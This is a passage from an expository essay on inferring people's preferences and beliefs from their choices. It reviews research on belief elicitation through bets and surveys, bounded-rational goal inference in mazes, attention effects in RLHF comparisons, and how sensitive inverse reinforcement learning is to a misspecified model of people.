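| How the proposer expects the chance of acceptance to rise | Offer if he wants only money | Offer if he is fair-minded |
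|---|---|---|
| From 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $6 | $3 | $6 |
| From 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $6 | $6 | $6 |
| From 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for all $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four care only about money. An observer who knew what each proposer expected could often tell the two kinds apart, but not in the second row, where both make the same offer.

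Manski gives another case in which a wrong assumption about beliefs leads a researcher to infer the wrong preference. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their earnings. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. Manski finds it implausible that students have rational expectations here, because labour economists disagree about what a degree is worth. Students also can't see what their older friends would have earned if those friends had chosen differently.

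He recommends asking for percentages. In a small survey before the 2000 American presidential election, ten of his 50 respondents said they would "probably" vote. When he asked for the percent chance, those ten gave answers from 40% to 100%. Respondents are as willing to answer such questions as ordinary ones, and they use the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%. Dominitz and Manski (1997), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, asked people for the chance that their household income would fall below each of several amounts, and used the answers to estimate each person's full range of expectations.

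An observer would need to ask the protester, at a minimum, how likely support is to rise if she blocks the road and how likely it is to rise if she lobbies instead. He would have to word the questions carefully. Manski describes a survey that asked students what they would earn with and without a degree. It deliberately gave no reason why they might or might not get one, because a student who imagines choosing college may also imagine being the sort of person who does well there. Similarly, the protester may picture a blockade just after the government has approved new wells, when support for a ban would rise anyway.

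### Betting on next month's poll

Many economists distrust what people say and study what they do instead. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, show how to infer a person's beliefs by offering her bets. They assume very little about what she wants, often only that she prefers more money to less, so her bets reveal what she thinks is likely. They then compare her beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that also explains her other choices.

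Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. In a companion paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman whose bets show that she believes this. After three heads, she turns down a bet that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She gives up a fruit to have the oranges on the side she thinks more likely, so she must prefer oranges. Although her choice is a mistake, an observer who understands the mistake can infer what she wants.

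Kőszegi and Rabin suggest the same approach for small investors who lose money by trading too often. These investors may enjoy trading or wrongly expect the shares they buy to do well. If they also bet that those shares will beat others, they are probably mistaken.

The protester raises the same question, so suppose an observer offers her a bet on whether support for the ban will be higher in next month's poll. She has a blockade planned. He will draw a number r at random between 0 and 1, and she has to name a cutoff, q, in advance. If r is below q, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r if support rises. Otherwise, she wins $1 with probability r if support does not rise. If p is her own probability of a rise, she should prefer to bet on it whenever

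$$p(1-r) > (1-p)\,r, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad r < p.$$

Her best cutoff is therefore p. Suppose the true chance of a rise after a blockade is 20%, and she names 80%. She will win 24 cents on average, whereas a cutoff of 20% would have won her 42. A protester who believes that blockades work would happily make this bet, but a saboteur who knows the true chance would have to give up 18 cents on average to look sincere.

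The observer was 89% sure that she wanted the ban. Her high cutoff makes him 99% sure if nine in ten mistaken protesters would name one but only one in ten saboteurs would. If half the saboteurs would name one, giving up 18 cents to protect their cover, he is 94% sure. Raising the prize to $1,000 would raise the cost of pretending to $180. A low cutoff would show that she isn't mistaken about blockades, but not that she is a saboteur, because a woman who blocks roads to make a stand would name one too.

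This bet measures what she expects to happen, not what she thinks the blockade will cause. She may have named 80% because she expects a heatwave to raise support whatever she does. The observer therefore needs a second bet for a month in which she lobbies, with each bet cancelled if she uses the other tactic. If she names 80% for blockades and 60% for lobbying, she thinks blockades work better. If she names 90% for lobbying instead, she thinks lobbying works better and has some other reason to blockade. A coin toss should decide which tactic she uses, so that she can't save blockades for promising months.

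The observer could also point out the conflict to the protester and see how she responds. In the laboratory experiment in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes*, people first chose rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. Many of those whose choices broke the rules later changed their choices. If the protester switches to lobbying when she sees her two numbers side by side, her blockades were probably a mistake.

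### When answers and bets mislead

Her bets reveal her beliefs only if money is worth the same to her however the poll turns out. Suppose she works for the campaign, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her when support falls, because donations fall too. Her best cutoff is p/(p + 2(1 − p)). If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the blockade will raise support, she should name 43%, and the observer will wrongly think she expects it to fail. A commenter in the online discussion *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* describes someone who might bet against the existence of the thing he has spent years studying, because winning would partly console him for the wasted time.

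People also bet to motivate themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin note that a woman who usually watches television may bet that she will exercise, to give herself a reason to do it. Others bet for show. *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* quotes and disputes the view that "bets reveal personality traits and public posturing", but a campaigner who bets in front of her supporters can hardly bet on failure, so a private bet would be better evidence of what she believes. The prize may also change her beliefs. In the model in *Priors and Desires*, people's beliefs shift with what they stand to gain, so an optimist who bets on a rise in support might then become more confident of it.

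Survey answers avoid some of these problems, but a saboteur can lie in a survey. Some people may also have no definite probability to report. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* discusses work that questions whether people have one, and Manski suggests letting them give a range.

A person's answers can also differ from the beliefs that guide her actions. When players in the lander study had no assistance, they rated their intuitive understanding of the physics at 4.58 out of 7, slightly above neutral, but rated the statement "I didn't crash" at 1.17. Asking them about gravity might well not have revealed the error that Reddy and colleagues inferred from their steering. Likewise, a protester at her kitchen table may say she has a 40% chance of success, but feel certain of it when she is sitting on the road with her friends.

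Even when a bet exposes a mistake, it may not show what the person really wants. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and then asks for them during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what she wants if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier plan is the better guide if she still wants a natural birth and is unable to hold out.

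### When the observer sees less than the person

To call a belief mistaken, the observer has to know the truth. That is easy for a coin, but the protester may have seen private polls that the observer hasn't. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study this problem in medical records in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine doctors who correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, an observer using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

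Their method assumes the opposite, that the doctors are nearly always right. It fits one reward function to the whole record, then finds the smallest adjustment for each patient that would make the doctors' choices look close to optimal. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing. The researchers tested this in a cancer simulator and on real intensive-care records by hiding data from the observer.

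| Data | What the observer can see | Choices that ordinary IRL matches | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one measurement | 94% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Two tissue measurements and time | 92% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 88% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Everything on record | 63% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and some unimportant measurements | 55% | 13.56 |
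| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 13.66 |

The adjustment grows when the observer loses useful information and barely changes when he loses unimportant information, as it should. But the method can't show that the doctors were right. If a tired doctor chooses the wrong drug, the method counts this as missing information too. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors. An observer who trusted the protester as completely could explain away any blockade. (Gaps in the record of what people did are a separate problem. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, handle these for drivers whose GPS signal comes and goes.)

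An observer can also be wrong about how a situation changes. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a system that learns from people's comparisons, as in RLHF, but has to guess at things it can't see, such as what a user intends. Its model of how these things change is slightly wrong, so every step adds a new error to what remains of the old ones. Under certain conditions, the expected error after t steps is at most

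$$c\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha},$$

where c depends on how wrong the model is, and α is smaller when different starting situations soon lead to similar ones. At α = 0.5 the error never exceeds 2c, but at α = 0.9 it could reach 10c. These errors carry over into the inferred reward. More comparisons reduce the error that comes from having a small sample, but they can't remove the part that comes from the wrong model.

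## A puzzle solver who fails to reach the goal

Someone who locks herself out of her house didn't think of her keys before the door closed. She usually knows how doors work, and nothing tempted her to leave the keys on the table. An observer who assumes she planned properly would have to conclude that she wanted to be outside without her keys.

People rarely make this mistake about each other, and even toddlers may avoid it. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five unfamiliar toys, such as a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart three times. Another ten watched him try three times and fail because his hand slipped off the end, but he showed no frustration. The other 20, in two control groups, saw neither. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

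The children who had seen the adult only fail pulled the dumbbell apart and completed the acts with the other toys as often as those who had seen the adult succeed. Children in the control groups did this much less often. In a second experiment, mechanical pincers slipped off the dumbbell in the same way, and the children who watched them were less likely to pull it apart. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers understand people, but not machines, as having goals.

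The toys themselves may have helped the children. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) hid the adult's actions behind a screen, so that infants saw each toy only before and after. In another version, infants saw the relevant parts of the toy brought together, but no attempt to use them. Over the full 20 seconds, both groups completed the act as often as infants who had watched failed attempts. Toddlers can therefore complete an act after watching someone fail at it, but it is less clear that they do so by working out what the adult wanted.

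### A planner who stops thinking early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, designed an observer that can infer a goal from a failed plan. They tested it on a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once, so a solver who wastes one may never reach her gem.

They model the solver as someone who plans a little, acts, and plans again:

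1. She draws a *search budget*, the number of positions she will examine before moving. After each position there is a 5% chance that her patience lapses, and she stops at the second lapse. On average she examines 38 positions.
2. She examines promising positions first. The probability that she looks at position s next is proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f is the number of steps needed to get there plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the gem. A higher γ makes her search more random. In the example below, her estimate ignores locked doors.
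3. When the budget runs out, she walks to the last position she examined.
4. She plans again when she gets there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

The puzzle solver may fail because she follows a bad plan, whereas a Boltzmann agent evaluates every move correctly and sometimes chooses the wrong one anyway.

The observer can't check every plan she might have made, so he works with a sample of guesses, known as *particles*. Each particle is a possible goal together with a partial plan for reaching it. After each move, he extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the particles that match what she did. He then drops poor particles and copies good ones. Occasionally he tries a new goal near her current position, or a new plan from the point where a particle stopped matching her path, so he can reconsider a gem he had ruled out. The probability that she wants each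 gem is the share of the total weight held by particles with that gem as the goal. The researchers call this method Sequential Inverse Plan Search.

### What the observer concludes when she wastes a key

In one example, the solver wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. She picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem. She ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. At step 19 she turns towards the first door to the blue gem, and at step 21 she unlocks it. She now has no key for the next door.

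When she picks up the first key, the observer still can't tell which of the three gems she wants. He rules out red when she passes its door, and settles on blue when she turns towards the blue gem's first door, before she makes the move that makes her fail. Her failure doesn't change his mind, because a planner who looks only a few steps ahead would be likely to fail this way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the same path to an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality. Early on, he thinks the solver most likely wants the red gem because it takes the fewest steps to reach, and he still thinks so after she has used the key. From then on his probabilities don't change, because she can no longer reach any gem and so every move is worth the same to her whichever gem she wants.

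A third observer uses a method from *plan recognition* that treats a plan as exponentially less likely the more its length exceeds that of the best plan. This method assumes that every goal can still be reached. When the last route closes, he goes back to giving all three gems equal probability, although he had already ruled out red. In another maze, the solver also wants blue, but after her mistake she can reach only the yellow gem. He concludes that she wants yellow.

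A small calculation shows why the assumption about planning matters so much. Suppose an observer thinks the solver is equally likely to want red or yellow. Red is behind two doors and yellow is in the open. She holds one key and can either unlock the first red door or go and fetch more keys. If she wants red, fetching keys is worth 5 to her and unlocking the door is worth 0, because she will be stuck. If she wants yellow, the two are worth 5 and 3, because the door is a short detour. (These numbers are invented.) With β at 1,

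$$P(\text{unlock} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{5}} \approx 0.7\%, \qquad P(\text{unlock} \mid \text{yellow}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 12\%.$$

She unlocks the door, and the Boltzmann observer becomes 95% sure that she wants yellow.

Now suppose she would notice the second door only at the 26th position she examined. With the search budget described above, she stops too early 39% of the time. If she wants red, she unlocks the first door whenever she stops too early, so her total chance of unlocking it is about 40%. The same move now makes the observer 77% sure she wants red. It is evidence that she wants red as long as she stops too early more than about 11% of the time, so he doesn't need to know her budget precisely.

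### Accuracy, speed and agreement with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Boltzmann observers on four tasks. One Boltzmann observer calculated the value of every move from scratch. Another had an unfair advantage because it was given the positions the solvers would pass through. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

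| Task | Possible goals | Limited-search observer | Boltzmann observer | Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

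The ordinary Boltzmann observer does no better than guessing on the gem and server tasks, mostly because there are too many positions to evaluate. The Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge ranks the true goal first slightly more often than the limited-search observer, so the limited-search observer's clearest advantage on these tasks is speed. Its main strength is inferring goals when someone fails irreversibly, but the averages barely reflect this because most of the tasks don't allow such failures.

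The test also favoured the method, since the researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same kind of planner that the method assumes. But it did nearly as well on paths from five people, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the blocks. In a pilot study, its probabilities also had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgements of ten paths, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer's.

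The observer has to be given a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement by generating possible goals as the person acts. For example, when someone stacks the letter i on the letter n, "pink" becomes a candidate. Many papers still use the Boltzmann model despite its known limits, including *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023).

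### Bad plans, slips and misspellings

Someone who turns back for her keys one step out of her house may just have moved too soon, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she probably forgot them. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues use this example to distinguish errors of execution from errors of planning (*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, 2021). They added execution errors to the limited-search model by giving the solver a small chance of making a random move instead of the planned one. They also let the solver confuse her goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word she means to spell.

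They then showed people animations of solvers making these mistakes. In one, the solver uses her key on the first of two doors to the red gem, much as in the calculation above. The 18 people in the analysis recognised she wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see she would never get it. The full model made the same inference, while the Boltzmann model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one she could reach without a key.

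In a second experiment, 27 people watched someone stack blocks to spell one of five words. When the stack read "paer", they inferred that the intended word was "pear". The Boltzmann model gave "reap" a higher probability, because "paer" can be rearranged into it in fewer moves.

Across all the animations, the full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. Simpler models did slightly better than the full model when the solver only slipped. The Boltzmann model also did well on bad plans in the word task, where the solver corrected most of them within a move or two. Random error can reasonably explain such a brief mistake, but not one that ruins the whole attempt.

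People seem able to infer someone's goal without identifying the mistake that person made. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether a mistake had occurred, participants noticed 81% of mistakes in the maze and 70% in the word task, but identified slips accurately only 20% of the time.

### Watching someone who is still learning

A solver who gets stuck today may fetch the spare keys tomorrow. The limited-search model does not include memory of earlier failures, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who improve. It calls people *no-regret learners* if their average losses shrink towards zero. Their behaviour reveals only their favourite action in each situation.

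Suppose a man eats at the same restaurant every night. He may love it and hate the others, or he may like them all equally. He makes no mistake in either case, so an observer could watch him for decades without finding out which is true.

The observer can easily guess the learner's favourite by assuming it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own. For example, if a learner loses 100 in total over 10,000 nights, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 a night. When there are several situations, the extra loss is at most 1 for each.

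Suppose instead that the learner is Boltzmann-rational about his current estimates of how good each option is, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then learn more by counting the learner's choices. If the learner picks three restaurants 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and β is 1, the first is worth log(60/30) ≈ 0.7 more than the second, and the second is worth log(30/10) ≈ 1.1 more than the third. His early mistakes distort these counts less and less over time.

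The guaranteed accuracy of this method depends on how often he chooses his least frequent option. The error bound is divided by that option's share of his choices, so it is ten times looser when the share is 1% than when it is 10%. A very reliable learner therefore reveals little about the options he avoids. The researchers also point out that their Boltzmann learner must eventually estimate every option perfectly, which real people with limited powers of calculation don't do. It is not yet known whether similar guarantees hold for such people.

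### Choices made without much attention

People also make mistakes because they don't look closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who compare two chatbot answers, as in RLHF. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that they choose the first answer is

$$\ell_z = \eta_z + \beta_z \Delta_z,$$

where Δ is how much better they would find that answer after careful thought, β is the attention that this comparison gets, and η is any habit, such as favouring the first answer shown. The ordinary Boltzmann model has no η and uses the same β for every comparison.

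Suppose 55% of people prefer one answer, so ℓ is 0.2, and suppose η is zero. The two answers may be nearly equal (Δ = 0.2, β = 1). Or one may be far better (Δ = 4), but the other's error is so well hidden that β is only 0.05. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Collecting more votes won't show which case it is, because only the product of β and Δ can be estimated from votes.

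If people pay more attention to some pairs than to others, an observer may even rank the answers wrongly. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people compare each pair 100 times. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 88 to 12 because the difference between them is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But when every pair comes up equally often, the standard reward model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first with 128 wins to A's 120.

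Low attention also makes each choice less informative. If two answers differ by 1 and β is 1, an observer needs at least 4 choices to identify the better one with at most a 5% risk of error. If β is 0.1, the observer needs at least 325.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. As the theory predicts, no single set of scores could fully explain the votes (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. Pooling different people and questions could also have caused it, so this is only modest evidence for the theory.

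Response times may help distinguish close comparisons from hidden ones. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, so this may not carry over to RLHF. An observer of the maze could still try something similar. If the solver unlocks the first door without pausing, she probably hasn't thought about the second.

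### When the failures continue

A single wasted key could easily be a mistake, but suppose the solver wastes it in the same maze ten times. An observer who assumes she is a no-regret learner would start to think opening the door is her favourite action. To check this, he should compare at least three explanations. She may want the gem but keep having bad luck with short searches, which lead her to unlock the door 40% of the time. She may want the gem but consistently overlook that keys run out, or she may enjoy opening doors, and in either of these cases she unlocks the door 95% of the time. The starting probabilities are again invented.

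| Explanation | Before any attempt | After 1 failure | After 5 failures | After 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the gem, sometimes searches too little | 90% | 79% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Wants the gem, has a blind spot | 8% | 17% | 71% | 80% |
| Enjoys opening doors | 2% | 4% | 18% | 20% |

Repeated failure rules out bad luck, but it doesn't help us tell whether the solver has a blind spot or an unusual goal. The odds between those two explanations stay at 4 to 1, as they did for the protester and the saboteur.

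If she has had a chance to learn from her mistake, her failure to do so can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose she sees the gem stuck behind the second door every time, and anyone with a blind spot has a 30% chance of realising her mistake after each failure. Only 4% of such people would still be making it on the tenth attempt, so the observer should now be about 86% sure that she enjoys opening doors. But if the game ends as soon as she opens the first door, she never finds out that she needed another key. Someone with a blind spot would then keep making the same mistake, so even after ten failures the observer should stay 80% sure that she wants the gem and has a blind spot.

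The protester never finds out either, so years of blockades are weak evidence that she wants the ban to fail. But the commuter sees the office clock every morning, so if she still takes the slow train after a year, she probably likes the ride.

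## Simulated agents with known biases and the cost of a wrong model

The protester's observer can't be certain whether he has attributed a false preference to her, because nobody can look up what she really wants. A researcher can check such inferences by using a simulated agent. She writes a reward function and a program that pursues it badly in a particular way, shows an observer only the resulting behaviour, and compares the reward he infers with the one she wrote.

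### Learning the planner from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) used simulated agents to test whether an observer could learn from data how people choose actions based on what they want. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and guessing the wrong one can do harm. For example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

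The simulated agents move around random 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares carry a reward or a penalty, and an agent sometimes slips sideways when it moves. One agent plans perfectly. Two are hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated, like the two diners. A myopic agent looks only a few steps ahead. An overconfident agent underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties, while an underconfident one takes long detours around them. Each of these six also has a version with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve agents.

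The observer represents the planner as a neural network that takes a grid and a reward function and produces a policy. If he knows the rewards, he can adjust the network until it produces the agent's policies. If he trusts the network, he can adjust the rewards instead. He can't learn both from behaviour alone, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, so Shah and colleagues tried adding one of two assumptions:

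- **Some rewards are known.** The observer trains the network on 7,000 grids where he knows what the agent wants, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The agent is nearly rational.** The observer knows none of the rewards. He trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the agent's policies.

Both methods also assume that an agent plans the same way on every grid. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward that plan earned.

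| Agent | Assume it is optimal | Assume Boltzmann noise | Learn the planner, some rewards known | Learn the planner, assume near-rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Boltzmann noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

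On average, learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming Boltzmann noise and about 20 higher than assuming optimality. But all four methods in the table used a neural network, which only approximates good planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning program that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98.1%. The exact program also beat both learning methods on all five biased agents without noise, although it allowed for none of their biases. It did badly on some of the noisy agents, scoring 8.7% on the one with only Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that an observer loses more by using a network than he gains by learning the bias.

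They suspect that assuming optimality works well for agents without noise because these agents usually end up on the best square. An assistant that knows where that square is can go there and stay. A high score therefore doesn't show that the observer has understood everything else the agent wants.

The method depended on assuming that agents were nearly rational. When the researchers adjusted the network and the rewards together without first training the network to imitate a perfect planner, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version best predicted agents' moves on grids with rearranged walls. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. Judging the two versions by their predictions would therefore have favored the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

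### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer can often infer an agent's reward better when the agent is irrational than when it plans perfectly. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, in 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions each, and told the observer exactly how each agent planned. After 30 steps of behaviour, every kind except the one based on loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the reward better than from a perfect planner. Many other strengths of these biases, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, and optimism helped the most.

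An optimist is informative because her behaviour depends more on what she wants than a perfect planner's does. In one example, an agent stands near a hole with two prizes in reach. A perfect planner backs away from the hole whichever prize is bigger, but an optimist heads for the bigger prize and so reveals which one it is.

Noise can help for a similar reason. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A perfect planner always takes the better option, so the observer never learns how much better it is. A planner with Boltzmann noise at β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell which value is right.

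Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars. The observer has to work out which of four weights she puts on keeping up her speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead drives off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed. The first column of results below shows the probability that the observer typically gave to the true weight, converted from the researchers' scores. The other two columns come from a different method of inference.

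| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 = same proportions) | Reward from acting on the inference (1 = best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With the most far-sighted driver, the observer does no better than guessing among the four weights. The similarity figures probably overstate how well the second method performs, because the researchers started its search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck.

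All these gains depend on knowing the bias. Assuming Boltzmann noise for agents with other biases could produce worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour.

Suppose a short-sighted agent can take a nearby prize worth 1 or a farther one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 to her. She can't see the far prize, so she always takes the near one. An observer who knows this learns nothing about the far prize from her choices. An observer who assumes that she sees both prizes and chooses with β = 1 expects her to take the near one 50% of the time if the far one is worth 1, but only 5% of the time if it is worth 4. After one trip he is 91% sure that the far prize is worth only 1, and after two he is 99% sure, even if it is actually worth 4.

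An approximate model of the bias may be good enough. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who knew the agent was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they had not tried this with real people.

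### Does a slightly wrong model give a slightly wrong reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether an observer can count on better inferences as his model of people improves. They measured the error in his model by how far its predictions are from a person's real choices. If π* is her real policy and π̃ is the one he predicts from the same reward, the error in state s is the *KL divergence*

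$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows when she often does things that he thought unlikely.

In the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a badly wrong estimate of their reward. When actions vary continuously, for any record of behaviour and any model, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as you like but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

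The proof can be illustrated by a man choosing where to sit on a mile-long beach. The observer's model says that people who like the west end mostly sit near it, and likewise for the east. The man likes the west end and fits the model, except that he is also very fond of one spot at the far east end. The spot is so narrow that he hardly ever sits exactly there, so the model is almost perfect. But if the observer happens to see him there, the observer will infer that he prefers the east end. Hong and colleagues admit that such a person is contrived, and that the observed action is unrepresentative of what he normally does.

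Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that both policies are *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, if increasing a reward has begun to make an action less likely, increasing it further must not make the action more likely again. If θ* stands for the numbers that define her true reward and θ̃ for the observer's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\,[D(s)].$$

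Halving the error in the model therefore halves the largest possible expected error in the reward. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of each reward falls away from its peak. For a choice between two options at β = 1, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is how often she picks the more common option. If she picks it 73% of the time, 2/c is at least 10, and if she picks it 99% of the time, 2/c is at least 202. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for someone who rarely varies her choices.

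The assumption can fail in ordinary settings too. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is the best action when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

They also bounded D for people with false beliefs or the wrong discount rate. The bound for false beliefs grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is very large for people who care a lot about the future. In their grids, with five actions and γ = 0.98, this bound is too loose to guarantee anything. For an error of 0.01 in someone's beliefs, it shows only that D is below 250, even if no reward exceeds 1.

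Their experiments were more encouraging. For simulated agents who underestimated slips, were short-sighted, or were still learning, small errors in the model produced small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues had used, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as the observer's model shifted from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. However, the observer had only one number to infer, and the theorem assumes that unlimited data would identify the reward.

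### What an observer can safely get wrong

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the same problem without assuming that the reward is identifiable. Let f be the observer's model, which gives the policy he expects for each reward function, and let g give the policy the person actually follows for each one. If her true reward is R\*, he infers some R for which f(R) = g(R\*). His model is *robust to misspecification* with g if every R he could infer is close enough to R\*.

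*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses two definitions of when an inferred reward function is close enough to the true one. The looser definition requires both functions to make the same policies optimal, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any error in that assumption. By the looser standard, an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise still gets the optimal policies right as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever pattern her errors follow. By the stricter standard, his model can be wrong only in its value of β. Even the looser guarantee does not cover the mistaken protester, because she usually takes the worse action.

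A yes-or-no standard can't distinguish a small error from a large one, and the straight-line distance that Hong and colleagues used has its own problem. Doubling every reward changes nobody's preferences but can move the reward function a long way, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together and imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore used a measure called STARC. It works in three steps:

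1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in ways that can't affect the value of one policy relative to another, such as paying a reward early and taking it back later.
2. Scale each result to length 1, so that units don't matter.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At a distance of 0.5, the angle between the two scaled functions is 60 degrees.

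By this measure, a wrong β does no harm, but any error in the discount rate or the transition function, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. In 2022, the same researchers had presumed that small errors of this kind would leave the two rewards similar, but their later theorems show that this can't be guaranteed.

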